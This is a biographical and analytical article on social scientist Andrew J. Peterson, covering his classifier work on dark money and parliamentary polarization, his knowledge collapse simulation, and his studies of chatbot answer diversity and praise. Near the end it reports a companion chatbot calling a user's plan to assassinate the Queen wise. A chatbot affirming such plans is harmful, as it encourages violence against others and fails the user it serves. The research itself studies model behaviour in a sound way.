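# Andrew J. Peterson: Academic Career and Research on AI

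## Education, academic posts and early research on political speech

Andrew J. Peterson is a social scientist at the University of Poitiers, in western France, who studies political texts and the behaviour of artificial intelligence. His best-known work is the 2024 paper *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, on how reliance on large language models (LLMs) could narrow what people know. LLMs, such as the models behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, a study of when chatbots praise their users, Peterson (2024) describes an LLM in simplified terms as a function that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far.

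Before he turned to LLMs, Peterson used older machine-learning methods to measure the hidden political activity of American nonprofits and the political distance between the main British parties.

### Education and posts

The earliest trace of his career is probably a November 2016 author note in *Big Data in Political Economy*, an issue of the Russell Sage Foundation's social science journal. It lists an Andrew Peterson as a doctoral candidate in the Department of Politics at New York University (NYU). This is probably the Poitiers scholar, though the name is common. The NYU login in the note begins with "ajp", and the University of Geneva's archive gives the Poitiers scholar's full name as Andrew Jerel Peterson. Arthur Spirling, his co-author on his next known paper, taught at NYU, and that paper uses the same kind of method and the same software library as the 2016 article.

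He had moved to Switzerland by January 2018, when *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest* (Peterson and Spirling, 2018) listed him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Geneva. He had presumably finished his doctorate by then, since such a post normally follows one, but the year and the awarding university are uncertain.

Peterson's GitHub account holds the replication files for the 2018 paper "Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest". The files list him as a postdoc at Geneva, while his profile names the University of Poitiers and also describes him as a data scientist at Elenchos.ai. The profile has no date, so it is unclear when he worked for Elenchos.ai or whether that work overlapped with his job at Poitiers.

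In the title note to his study of chatbot praise, which he revised in February 2025, Peterson gives his position as "Assistant Professor (Maître de conférences)" at Poitiers. A maître de conférences holds a permanent teaching and research post at a French public university and ranks below a full professor (*professeur des universités*). The rank has no exact English equivalent, and Loch (2025), in *Ives, Andrew*, a profile of a scholar of North American studies at Caen, translates it as "Associate Professor". Peterson's post is therefore not the fixed-term, pre-tenure job that "assistant professor" often means in the United States.

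His place within the university is less clear. HAL, the French open archive for research, files the knowledge collapse paper in the collection of TECHNE, a Poitiers laboratory. According to *TECHNE Technologies numériques pour l'éducation*, an entry in the French national register of research units (RNSR), the laboratory dates from 2012, works on digital technology for education and has its address in the Faculty of Letters and Languages. The filing suggests a link with TECHNE but does not prove that Peterson is a member. His department, his teaching, the year he arrived in Poitiers and the length of his stay in Geneva are unknown.

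Given what is known of Peterson's training and early publications, "political scientist" or "computational social scientist" is a safer description of his work up to 2018 than "economist", which some sources use. He was in NYU's politics department, and Princeton University's research catalogue classes *Political Analysis*, the journal that published the 2018 paper, under political science and sociology. EconPapers, an index of economics research, also lists the paper, but as part of a series covering the journal, so the listing is not evidence of its authors' discipline. The 2016 article is closer to economics, since it appeared in an issue on political economy and one of the issue's two editors, Atif Mian, was an economist. The "economist" label may come more from the 2024 paper, which models people choosing between traditional sources and cheaper AI-assisted ones, a style of reasoning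 common in economics.

### Finding political nonprofits

Peterson wrote the 2016 article "Shining the Light on Dark Money" with Drew Dimmery, a fellow doctoral candidate. It starts from a gap in American disclosure rules, which let most nonprofits keep their donors secret. Money that reaches politics through these groups ("dark money") is therefore hard to trace. The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, had no good way to tell which of many thousands of organisations were political, and it caused a scandal when it tried to pick them out by words such as "tea party" in their names.

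Dimmery and Peterson built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. It labelled each organisation "political" or "nonpolitical" based on the text of its website. They searched for the websites of 435,495 organisations and found valid ones for 339,818. For examples of political groups, they tried two sources: 3,255 organisations with political keywords in their names, and 8,343 that had reported to the IRS attempts to influence legislation or elections. To both sets they added the web pages of 10,921 political action committees, which exist to spend money on politics.

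They chose naive Bayes, a simple algorithm that counts how often each word occurs in the two classes of text. It then combines the evidence from all the words on a new site, treating each word as independent of the others. "Congress" and "republican" raised a site's score, while "church" and "scholarship" lowered it.

Many political groups were wrongly labelled "nonpolitical", whereas the opposite error was rare. Dimmery and Peterson therefore weighted the examples so that a resemblance to a known political group counted heavily. To check the classifier, they paid online workers to look up a sample of 408 nonprofits and judge whether each was political. At the cutoff they chose, the classifier trained on IRS answers caught 85 percent of the organisations that the workers judged political, compared with 8 percent for the IRS answers alone. It also produced many false alarms, correctly recognising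 only 57 percent of the nonpolitical groups.

From these scores they estimated that nonprofits devoted $760 million to politics in 2011. For each organisation above the cutoff, they multiplied its revenue by the proportion of flagged groups that really are political (0.4215) and by the share of its budget that a political group spends on politics, which they set at 1 percent. They counted hospitals, schools and human services charities as zero. They acknowledge that the 1 percent is not based on data and invite readers to substitute their own figure. At 0.1 percent the total drops to $76 million, far below the $309 million that the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that tracks money in American politics, had estimated for 2011 and 2012 together. Dimmery and Peterson call their estimate conservative and point out that one large group, Crossroads GPS, spent nearly half its budget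 directly on politics, though they concede that it is an extreme case. The list of likely political organisations is more reliable than the dollar figure, which mainly illustrates what the list might imply.

### Classifier accuracy as a measure of polarization

The 2018 paper studied classification errors, which the dark money project had treated as a problem to measure and correct. Peterson and Spirling wanted to know how polarized the British House of Commons had been over time, defining polarization as the average difference between the positions of the two main parties, Labour and the Conservatives. Researchers who study the United States Congress usually infer such positions from recorded votes, but this fails in Britain because members of Parliament (MPs) nearly always vote with their party and the rare rebellion is hard to interpret. Surveys of MPs and records of the motions they co-sign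 are hard to extend back beyond the modern period.

Records of parliamentary speeches go back a long way, and Peterson and Spirling use them to measure polarization. If a program can easily classify MPs by party from what they say, the parties must be talking differently, which Peterson and Spirling take as a sign of high polarization. If the program often misclassifies MPs, they take polarization to be low.

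They used essentially the whole official record of debates from 1935 to 2013, with 3,573,778 speeches in 78 parliamentary sessions. They reduced each speech to counts of the words it contained and ignored word order, an approach known as a "bag of words". They used the same vocabulary of 24,726 words for every session, excluding any word that appeared in fewer than 200 speeches. They also gave the program some information on the subject of each debate.

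For each session, they trained four fast algorithms to predict the speaker's party and kept the one that did best. They divided the speeches into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test, so that each algorithm was always tested on speeches it had not been trained on. They also weighted the speeches so that both parties counted equally. A speech by party *p* received the weight *n* / (2*n*ₚ), where *n* is the number of speeches in the session and *n*ₚ is the number by party *p*. In a session with 60,000 Conservative and 40,000 Labour speeches, the weights would be about 0.83 and 1.25, giving each party a total weight of 50,000.

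The program then gave each speech a probability of being Conservative. Each MP's score was the average across all their speeches, and an MP with a score of one half or more counted as a Conservative. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct.

In an invented parliament of 100 MPs, 50 from each party, the program places 47 Conservatives and 48 Labour members correctly in one session, an accuracy of 95%. Some decades later it places 31 and 29 correctly, an accuracy of 60%, not much better than the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. By the paper's logic, the earlier session was more polarized. The scores can be used only to rank the sessions, not to measure how far apart the parties were in either one, because they depend on the algorithm as well as on the politicians.

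This dependence could be a serious weakness if a different algorithm produced a different history. Peterson and Spirling tested this with gradient-boosted trees, a slower and more powerful method that combines many small decision rules. Average accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but the ups and downs over the decades stayed the same.

They also ran simulations in which they set the true level of polarization themselves. Each simulated parliament had 600 members, half from each party, and every member gave one 100-word speech. Some of the words were "noise", unrelated to party. For the rest, Conservatives chose a "right" word with probability *a* and a "left" word with probability 1 − *a*, and Labour members did the reverse. When *a* is one half, the parties use the same words equally often, and when it is 1, they share only the noise words. Accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent as the two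 vocabularies separated, as it should for a measure of polarization.

In a second simulation, Peterson and Spirling held the partisan difference constant and increased the share of noise. Little changed up to about 60 percent noise, but beyond that the parties began to look more alike than they were. A parliament that spent more time on procedure, for example, might therefore appear more moderate. Heavy noise also makes the estimates for individual MPs less precise. In the real debates, the estimates were not noticeably less precise in the decades after the war, when the parties seemed close, so noise is unlikely to explain that closeness.

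The results mostly match historians' existing accounts. Polarization fell quickly in the 1930s and reached its lowest point during the Second World War, when the parties governed together under Winston Churchill. It rose after Labour's victory in 1945, then increased slowly through the long "postwar consensus". It jumped when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979, peaked around 1987, and declined after Tony Blair became Labour leader in 1994, steeply from about 2001. A statistical test for abrupt changes identified September 1948, November 1978 and June 2001. The main finding was that the Commons at the time of the study was about as polarized as in the mid-1960s, in the middle of the consensus years. The data end in 2013 at the latest, so they do not cover the conflicts over Brexit.

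The method's agreement with historical accounts is reassuring but weak evidence, because Peterson and Spirling knew in advance what pattern to expect. They also compare their results with scores from the Manifesto Project, a research programme that codes election manifestos and places each party on a left-right scale. The gap between the Labour and Conservative scores follows the same broad outline, with a peak in the Thatcher years. Session by session, however, the two series correlate at only about 0.16, which Peterson and Spirling call reasonable, although it means that one series accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the other. This loose fit does not refute the method, since manifestos differ from speeches and parties write them before a parliament meets, but it leaves the simulations and the historical narrative as the main evidence for the method.

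The method's largest limit is that parties can differ in vocabulary for reasons other than polarization. Peterson and Spirling expect it to work best where both sides discuss the same subject and can choose their own words freely, as in a legislative debate, a committee or a court. If one party talks about farming and the other about defence, a classifier will separate them easily, however much or little they disagree. The method will also mislead if something forces only one side to change its vocabulary. Government office may do this to some degree, because ministers defend policy and the opposition questions it, whatever their ideologies. During the wartime coalition, both main parties had ministers. Peterson and Spirling advise researchers to inspect the words that separate the parties before they treat a rise in accuracy as a rise in polarization.

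## The 2024 model of knowledge collapse

Peterson posted the first version of *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* on arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, on 4 April 2024. On 22 April he replaced it with a longer version that added a section measuring the variety of real chatbot answers. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in January 2025 and included it in its June 2025 issue.

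Peterson argues that easier access to information can leave the public knowing less, contrary to the view that it can only make people better off. LLMs tend to give the most common answer to a question, and if that answer is also much easier to get than any other, people may stop looking for the rest. He compares this to the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching for lost keys under the lamp because it is easier to see there.

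### What the term means

Peterson defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and useful. He includes beliefs because a document in an archive is of no use if everyone thinks it is too hard or pointless to look for. He notes that knowledge has shrunk before, as when later builders lost the Roman recipe for durable concrete and when many languages and religious beliefs vanished without trace.

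In an appendix, Peterson defines knowledge collapse more precisely. He distinguishes everything that human communities have ever known in common from "human working knowledge", the part that readily comes to mind. A team of biologists with access to every record could list far more animals than a survey of the whole human race would produce in a day, but the shorter list shapes most decisions. He also defines an "epistemic horizon", the knowledge that a community thinks it possible and worthwhile to have. Knowledge collapse is the shrinking of working knowledge and of this horizon relative to the historical stock of shared knowledge. In its mathematical form, the variance (spread) of the distribution of knowledge approaches zero over time, until only a single point remains, a much more extreme outcome than any in his simulation.

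Model collapse is a separate process that affects AI systems. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 to describe what happens when developers train a model on text or images that an earlier model produced. The output first loses rare material and can later settle into a narrow range unlike the original data. Peterson reprints one of their examples, in which a small language model continues a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation of retraining, it produces a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

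Peterson calls his concern the "inverse" of this because it is about what people know. Unlike AI models, which cannot choose their training data, people can choose what to read. If unusual knowledge becomes scarce, it should become more valuable, and some people may spend more to find it. He built the simulation to see when this is enough to prevent a collapse.

Peterson draws on economic research about knowledge spillovers, in which one person's learning benefits others, and on overlapping generations models, in which new cohorts inherit what earlier ones left behind. He also draws on research about information cascades, in which people see others' choices but not their private evidence, and so may ignore their own evidence and copy them.

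Like Peterson's work on polarization, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* relies on simulations in which the truth is known in advance. Peterson does not say that the earlier work led to this paper, so any link is an inference. In the paper's first version, he thanks Drew Dimmery, his co-author on the dark money article, for comments.

### How the simulation works

The simulated community has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. The "truth" is a bell-shaped curve, technically a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has slightly thicker tails than the familiar normal curve. Widely shared knowledge lies in the middle and specialised or unusual knowledge in the tails. In each round, a person has three options:

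- Pay full price for a sample, meaning one random draw from the whole curve. This represents reading the book or working in the archive.
- Pay less for an AI sample, drawn from a version of the curve cut off at 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This represents reading a two-paragraph summary.
- Do nothing.

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. Only a little over half of the area under the curve lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, so the default AI leaves out much more than arcane knowledge.

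Every sample that anyone buys also goes into public knowledge. The program takes the 100 most recent samples, places a small smooth bump at each one and adds the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The result is a curve representing what the public believes. The program then calculates how far this curve lies from the true one, using the Hellinger distance:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x* )

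Here *p* and *q* are the two curves. The distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If an AI keeps only a share *P* of the true curve, the distance between the cut curve and the full one is √(1 − √*P*). With the default cut-off this is about 0.5, so a public that learned only from the AI would be roughly that far from the truth, before any smoothing or generational change.

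A person earns a reward for moving public knowledge closer to the truth. If a sample reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, its value is 0.1. The program multiplies this value by the person's "type", a number mostly between 1 and 7 that can represent ability or optimism about innovation. Peterson compares the reward to a patent, which rewards an inventor for adding something new to public knowledge.

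The price of an AI sample is δ times the full price. Peterson calls δ the discount rate, although a lower δ means a bigger discount, so 0.8 is 20 percent off and 0.5 is half price. As an invented example of how this affects people's choices, suppose a full sample costs 10 points. Before multiplying by type, people expect a full sample to be worth 10 points and an AI sample 9. The table gives each person's expected gain after paying.

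| Person's type | Full sample | AI sample, δ = 0.8 | AI sample, δ = 0.5 | Choice at δ = 0.8 | Choice at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2 | −0.8 | 2.2 | Nothing | AI |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | AI | AI |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 22 | Full | AI |
| 6 | 50 | 46 | 49 | Full | Full |

At half price, the person of type 3 gives up the full sample. The person of type 0.8, who would otherwise have learned nothing, starts to use AI. Both choices make sense for the individual but add to the middle of the public curve. With these numbers and Peterson's mix of types, the share of people buying full samples would fall from about 73 percent to about 11 percent.

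People estimate what a sample will be worth from the rewards that everyone saw in earlier rounds, and a learning rate, η, sets how quickly they revise the estimate. This lets the community correct itself. As AI samples accumulate in the middle of the distribution, a sample from the tails moves public knowledge further towards the truth and earns a larger reward, and people who notice will go back to sampling from the full distribution.

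Generational turnover works against this correction. In the default version, a new generation arrives every 10 rounds and treats existing public knowledge as the full range of what can be known. It then draws all its samples, including those taken without AI, from a curve no wider than that, and the AI's cut-off shrinks in proportion. In the extreme case of a generation that had learned only from the AI, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 would shrink to one of about 0.42. The next AI would then cut off at about 0.31 instead of 0.75.

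### Results

With no discount on AI, public knowledge was close to the truth after nine generations, at a Hellinger distance of 0.09. The distance was 0.22 when AI was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. These figures are for a learning rate of 0.05 and the default cut-off and turnover.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* summarises this as public knowledge being "2.3 or 3.2 times" further from the truth because of AI. The first number is right, allowing for rounding, but the second should be about 4.4 (0.40 divided by 0.09), and no rounding of the two distances could bring it below about 4.1. The 3.2 could just about describe the increase over the baseline instead of the ratio, but then the first number would be about 1.4. Both preprint versions contain the discrepancy. The journal abstract repeats only the 2.3.

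Faster learning reduced the damage. Peterson varied the learning rate from 0.001, at which people hardly revise their estimates, to 0.1. Fast learning could make up for a larger AI discount, and when the discount was small, even slow learning did little harm.

The rule for this learning appears to contain a misprint, again in both preprint versions. It reads:

*v*ₜ = *v*ₜ₋₁ + η · (*v*ₜ₋₁ − *I*ₜ₋₁)

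Here *v* is the estimated value of a type of sample and *I* is the value people observed. If people expect 10 and observe 20, a learning rate of 0.05 should raise their estimate to 10.5, but the printed rule lowers it to 9.5. The two terms in the bracket should be swapped. The simulation probably used the correct rule, because with the printed one faster learning would move estimates away from the evidence, which seems unlikely to have protected public knowledge.

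The AI's cut-off also made a large difference. The damage was severe at 0.25 standard deviations, where the AI covered only about the middle fifth of the curve, and almost absent at 2 standard deviations, where it covered about 95 percent. In this model, the harm comes from AI being narrow as well as cheap. Acemoglu et al. (2026) describe another way AI can cause harm: where it substitutes for human effort, better AI increasingly discourages people from learning, because it gives them most of what they need.

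Whether "collapse" is the right word depends on generational turnover. Without turnover, the public at worst lost the tails beyond the AI's cut-off, and the distribution then stayed stable. With turnover, the loss was clearly larger, though it made little difference whether a new generation arrived every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Peterson's more alarming claim, that the loss leads to further loss, therefore depends on the assumption that each generation mistakes the knowledge it inherits for all the knowledge there is.

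He defends that assumption with the idea of an information cascade. People may reason that if a neglected subject were worth studying, someone would already have studied it. His historical example is early Christianity, whose scribes copied approved texts and neglected others, so later readers assumed the missing works had little value. He also suggests that the "generations" could be layers of AI instead of human generations, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that other people edited with AI. The narrowing could then happen quickly.

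Both stories are plausible, but the rule is stricter than either. In the simulation, a new generation cannot recover the lost tails even by paying full price, whereas a real scholar can still open an old book that nobody has read for decades. Peterson's best answer comes from his definition, under which a book that nobody thinks worth opening is lost for practical purposes. But that makes rediscovery unlikely, not impossible as it is in the simulation.

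### The main assumptions

Peterson treats knowledge as a single curve along one dimension. He calls this "simply a metaphor" and does not claim that truth has this shape. He chose the curve because its mathematics is well understood and it has a large centre and long tails, as he thinks knowledge does. The exact shape matters little. A normal curve gave similar results, and much thicker tails worsened the outcome mainly when AI was more than 30 percent cheaper.

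A bigger difficulty is that every part of the curve counts as true in the model, so losing any of it takes the public further from the truth. Real tails contain neglected insights, but also errors and crank theories, and losing some of the latter would be a gain. Peterson says in the appendix that by "knowledge" he means beliefs and statements of all kinds, some of which contradict each other. The main result is therefore best read as a claim that the public's range of ideas becomes less representative, and it does not show that people come to believe more falsehoods.

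He also assumes that AI always cuts off the tails. He cites research showing that LLMs recall common facts better than rare ones and under-represent minority viewpoints, and he tests a range of cut-offs. Later evidence suggests that the assumption is broadly right but too rigid. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models give more varied answers than older ones, though still less varied than a web search. It also reports that answers were more varied when a model could look up documents first. The simulation leaves out the possibility that AI also makes rare knowledge easier to obtain, for example by translating an obscure text or finding it in a large archive. Peterson acknowledges that technology can work this way and gives the digitisation of archives as an example, but in his model AI only makes knowledge near the centre easier to obtain.

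The third assumption is that the public cannot judge the claims it receives. Individuals earn rewards only for real progress towards the truth, but every sample counts equally towards public knowledge, however little it adds. Peterson argues that the public has limited attention and faces too many claims to evaluate each one, while an innovator has a narrow focus and eventually finds out whether an idea worked. He also considers whether people who knew that their samples came from a cut-off curve could work out the missing parts. A statistical method for this exists, but he says there is no known real-life equivalent for recovering the original knowledge from AI output.

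This is probably the weakest of the three. Editors, reviewers and teachers exist partly to give some claims more weight than others, and a community that valued one good archival discovery above fifty similar summaries would keep more of its tails. A related model suggests that such judgement can matter a great deal. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) recounts how Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could learn from an AI as well as from one another. They started from Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not leave a population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox held when people simply copied, but disappeared when they could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copy had failed.

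### Recommendations

Peterson says his work "does not justify an outright ban" on AI. He wants safeguards against widespread or complete reliance on it. His proposals roughly match the three settings that mattered most in the simulation: how well people recognise the value of rare knowledge, whether narrowing builds up over generations, and how much the AI leaves out.

To keep people in touch with rare knowledge, Peterson suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book itself and point out what the summary distorts. Governments arguably do something similar when they fund scholarship and art that the market would not pay for. He proposes adding such subsidies to the model but has not simulated them, so the paper gives no estimate of how large they would need to be. He also wants attention to how AI affects the income of journalists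 who produce new information rather than merely pass it on.

To keep the narrowing from compounding, Peterson advises developers not to build AI systems that depend on other AI systems' output. At a minimum, that requires a serious effort to tell human text from AI text. It would also help to preserve access to original documents, for instance by having models retrieve them when answering a question.

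His last proposals concern the answers LLMs give. Peterson thinks that hallucination, in which an LLM presents fiction as fact, may be a smaller problem than unrepresentative answers, because people can often check a concrete fact. If someone asks what causes inflation and the model replies "monetary policy", the answer is not made up, but it leaves out the other main schools of economic thought. Training may encourage such replies, since the people who rate a model's answers may prefer simple ones. He recommends that developers seek out more diverse training texts and monitor the diversity of their models' output. He also recommends that teachers get students to ask how much of the range of possible answers an AI has given them, as well as whether its answer is true.

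## Measuring the diversity and moral judgements of language models' answers

Anyone who wants to monitor the diversity of an LLM's output needs a standard to judge it by. Peterson proposed several in the revised version of the knowledge collapse paper. He also tested the output of real models, which his simulation had assumed to be narrow. Later in 2024 he studied the praise and criticism that chatbots give their users. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

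### Standards for a representative answer

Peterson's strictest standard, "strong uniform representativeness", requires every possible answer to be equally likely. If there are *n* languages in the world, an LLM asked to name one should pick each with probability 1/*n*. He considers this unreasonable for many purposes. His weakest standard, "minimal representativeness", requires only that every language has some chance of appearing. An LLM usually gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it could meet this standard even if some languages never appeared in practice.

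Between the two is "task-pragmatic representativeness", which gives each item *x* a weight *w*(*x*) that suits the task:

*P*(*x*) = *w*(*x*) / (sum of the weights of all items)

A doctor who asks for possible infections probably wants the most common ones first. Languages could be weighted by number of speakers, though a historian interested in dead languages would need a different weighting. The table applies these standards to three languages, as if no others existed, and compares the results with how often two small models named each language in a test by Peterson.

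| Language | Speakers (millions) | Equal chances | Weighted by speakers | Share of the models' mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 68 | 33% | 29% | 81% |
| Tagalog | 83 | 33% | 35% | 10% |
| Tamil | 87 | 33% | 37% | 9% |

In that test, Peterson asked Phi-2 and Llama2-13b to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times, Tagalog 64 times and Tamil 58 times. Italian ranks 29th in the world by number of speakers, so a list of the twenty largest languages would leave it out. The models named a sign language, German Sign Language, just once, although about 72 million people use sign languages. Peterson concedes that these people use more than 300 sign languages. The comparison with Italian therefore works only under a fourth standard he proposes, which weights whole groups instead of single items.

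If each of the 200 lists had named Italian once, the count would be 200, not 508. Peterson (2025) explains in *knowledge-collapse*, the code he published with the paper, that he made such counts with a simple text search, so the figure probably includes repeats within a list. His search for sign languages also covered words such as "deaf" and "gesture", so a narrow search term does not explain why he found only one.

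### Philosophers on well-being

For a larger test, Peterson asked GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-3-sonnet, Gemini-pro and Llama2-70b what human well-being depends on, a question with no agreed answer. He used five versions of the prompt, pushing harder for variety in each. He then matched the philosophers and schools of thought in the answers to a list of 2,693 that he had compiled from the models' output and the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

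He measured diversity with Shannon's index, which ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat:

*H*′ = −∑ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all mentions that went to philosopher or school *i*. The index is high when the mentions spread evenly over many names. Dividing it by its maximum, ln(2,693) or about 7.9, gives Pielou's evenness index, which runs from 0 to 1. Peterson reports these evenness scores for three of the models:

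| Prompt | Claude-3-sonnet | Gemini-pro | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plain question, "according to philosophers" | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2. "According to diverse philosophers" | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 3. As many diverse philosophers and traditions as possible | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 4. A list of twenty names | 0.57 | not reported | 0.50 |
| 5. Up to twenty names from a given region | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

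Peterson concludes that only the fifth prompt made a significant difference. In the other scores, adding the word "diverse" oddly made the answers of all three models less diverse, and he does not discuss this. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the drop was like going from about 77 equally common names to about 19.

The fifth prompt succeeded partly because Peterson ran it with 34 regions or cultures, such as China and the Islamic world, so some of the variety came from the questions. The result shows that the models could name many more thinkers than they named when not asked about a particular region or culture. But a user has to know which traditions to ask about, and that awareness is part of what Peterson fears people will lose.

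Across all the prompts, the models mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the contemporary American philosopher Martha Nussbaum 1,080 times. They mentioned Avicenna, one of the most important philosophers of the medieval Islamic world, 83 times under two names. Peterson also had the impression, which he did not measure, that answers tended to name Western thinkers but reduce other traditions to general principles without naming anyone, which gives a curious reader little to look up.

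Peterson admits that Aristotle is a good answer to this question and that words such as "philosophers" may have steered the models away from religious traditions. The evenness index also compares the answers with the uniform standard that he finds unreasonable. A good philosophy textbook would also score well below 1, and without a comparison with such sources, it is hard to tell how much narrower the models were than the sources they might replace.

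### Praise for what users plan to do

Peterson finished *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, his latest known paper, in November 2024. The journal *AI and Ethics* accepted the revised version. The paper's HAL record lists TECHNE as his laboratory, which is better evidence that he belongs to it than the way the knowledge collapse paper was filed.

Researchers had usually studied the values of LLMs by giving them survey questions or moral tests. Peterson objects that few people use chatbots this way, and that a model's stated opinions may differ from its behaviour, as people's often do. He instead gave models statements of what a user intended to do, such as "I'm thinking of campaigning for" a named politician, and looked at whether they encouraged the user. In one example, GPT-4o began its reply about Joe Biden with "That's great!", but called campaigning for Donald Trump "a significant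 decision". Claude-3-sonnet declined to give an opinion on either.

He also argues that such replies could matter. One man told a companion chatbot that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was wise. He later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Peterson claims only that people announce their plans to chatbots, not that the chatbot caused the break-in.

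His three experiments used the same six models, chosen in June 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-3-Sonnet, Gemini-1.5-flash, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen-1.5-32B. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six, scored each reply +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for a neutral answer and −1 for criticism. Under the scoring instructions, even a gentle suggestion to reconsider counted as criticism. Peterson reviewed the ambiguous cases by hand, which were generally under 1 percent of the total.

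### News sources: trustworthiness or ideology?

In the first experiment, users announced plans to support or oppose a news source. For each source, Peterson wrote eight supportive statements, such as a plan to give an uncle a subscription, and eight hostile ones. He took ratings of each source's ideology and trustworthiness from Ad Fontes Media, a company that evaluates news outlets.

The models praised right-leaning sources slightly less. But those sources also had lower trustworthiness ratings, as did sources at either political extreme, so the difference might have reflected unreliability rather than politics. To separate the two, Peterson used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. He then repeated the analysis with ideology ratings from another organisation, AllSides.

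The table shows how much each factor changed the probability of praise, in percentage points, apparently for a typical difference between sources (one standard deviation). A negative number under ideology means less praise for sources further to the right.

| Model | Trustworthiness | Ideology (Ad Fontes) | Trustworthiness, AllSides check | Ideology (AllSides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 2.6 | −0.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
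| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 5.7 | −2.1 | 5.1 | −2.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1.3 | −0.3 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 | −2.7 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 4.8 | −4.1 | 5.0 | −3.9 |

Peterson concludes that trustworthiness drives praise more than ideology does. The results for four of the models fit that conclusion well. For Qwen the two effects are nearly equal, and for Llama ideology has the larger effect when the AllSides ratings are used. All the effects are small. Before any adjustment, trustworthiness and ideology each account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in praise.

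The conclusion also relies on a single measure of trustworthiness, since Peterson found no public alternative to the Ad Fontes ratings. If the company's raters were biased against right-wing outlets, adjusting for their ratings would hide the same bias in the models. The data also have visible problems. Newsmax and the Daily Signal appear left of centre, whereas AllSides puts both on the right. Peterson calls the findings preliminary and says establishing a causal effect would take more research.

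When Peterson calculated each source's praise score, he reversed the scores for hostile statements, so that criticising a user for opposing a newspaper counted in the newspaper's favour. The regressions seem to use the scores from before this reversal, which may be a further flaw. Replies to hostile statements score on average about 1.02 points lower in the regressions than replies to supportive ones. If those scores are unreversed, the average after reversal should be about half that gap, or 0.51, and the paper reports 0.515. With unreversed scores, a model that favoured trustworthy sources would score higher on supportive statements and lower on hostile ones, and the two effects would partly cancel. The true effects of both trustworthiness and ideology could therefore differ from those in the table.

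### World leaders

In another experiment, Peterson used similar statements about 398 political figures, mostly heads of state and government, to test whether models favoured politicians from their developer's home country. Four of the models were American, one was French (Mixtral) and one was Chinese (Qwen).

He found no significant home advantage (estimated effect 0.048, standard error 0.049). The leaders rated most and least favourably were largely the same across models.

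This is weak evidence that no bias exists. Few of the leaders came from the models' home countries, and Peterson's adjustment for differences between countries may have removed some of the bias he was looking for. People also often dislike their own leaders, so a model that reflected opinion in its home country would not necessarily praise them.

### Everyday ethics and the reticence-alignment tradeoff

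For the ethics experiment, Peterson used a list of actions that 234 people had rated in an earlier study by Schramowski and colleagues. Smiling at a friend was rated 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and misinforming a friend was rated 0.18. He dropped the vaguest actions, wrote an opposite for each of the rest and turned them into 2,016 statements of intent. The model's score for an action was its response to that action minus its response to the opposite, so scores could range from −2 to +2.

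The models' scores ranked the actions much as people had. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.65 and 0.81. There were few clear exceptions, though the models perhaps rated being a feminist more favourably than people did, and killing mosquitoes less favourably. The match varied more within narrower categories of action. Peterson warns that the human ratings had been public since 2021, so they may have been in the models' training data.

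The table shows each model's "engagement", Peterson's term for how often it gave praise or criticism instead of a neutral reply, and how well the model matched the human ratings.

| Model | Engagement: news | Engagement: leaders | Engagement: ethics | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88% | 91% | 71% | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 73% | 71% | 69% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 72% | 56% | 61% | 0.77 |
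| Claude-3-Sonnet | 35% | 30% | 64% | 0.75 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 75% | 72% | 64% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 83% | 72% | 0.65 |

Claude usually stayed neutral about news and politicians, but on ethical questions it judged users about as often as the other models. Peterson sees this as a "reticence-alignment tradeoff", in which a model cannot both withhold its opinions and respond to moral choices as people would. He attributes Claude's behaviour to its developer, Anthropic, which trained it to avoid taking political sides but to give direct feedback when a user's situation calls for it.

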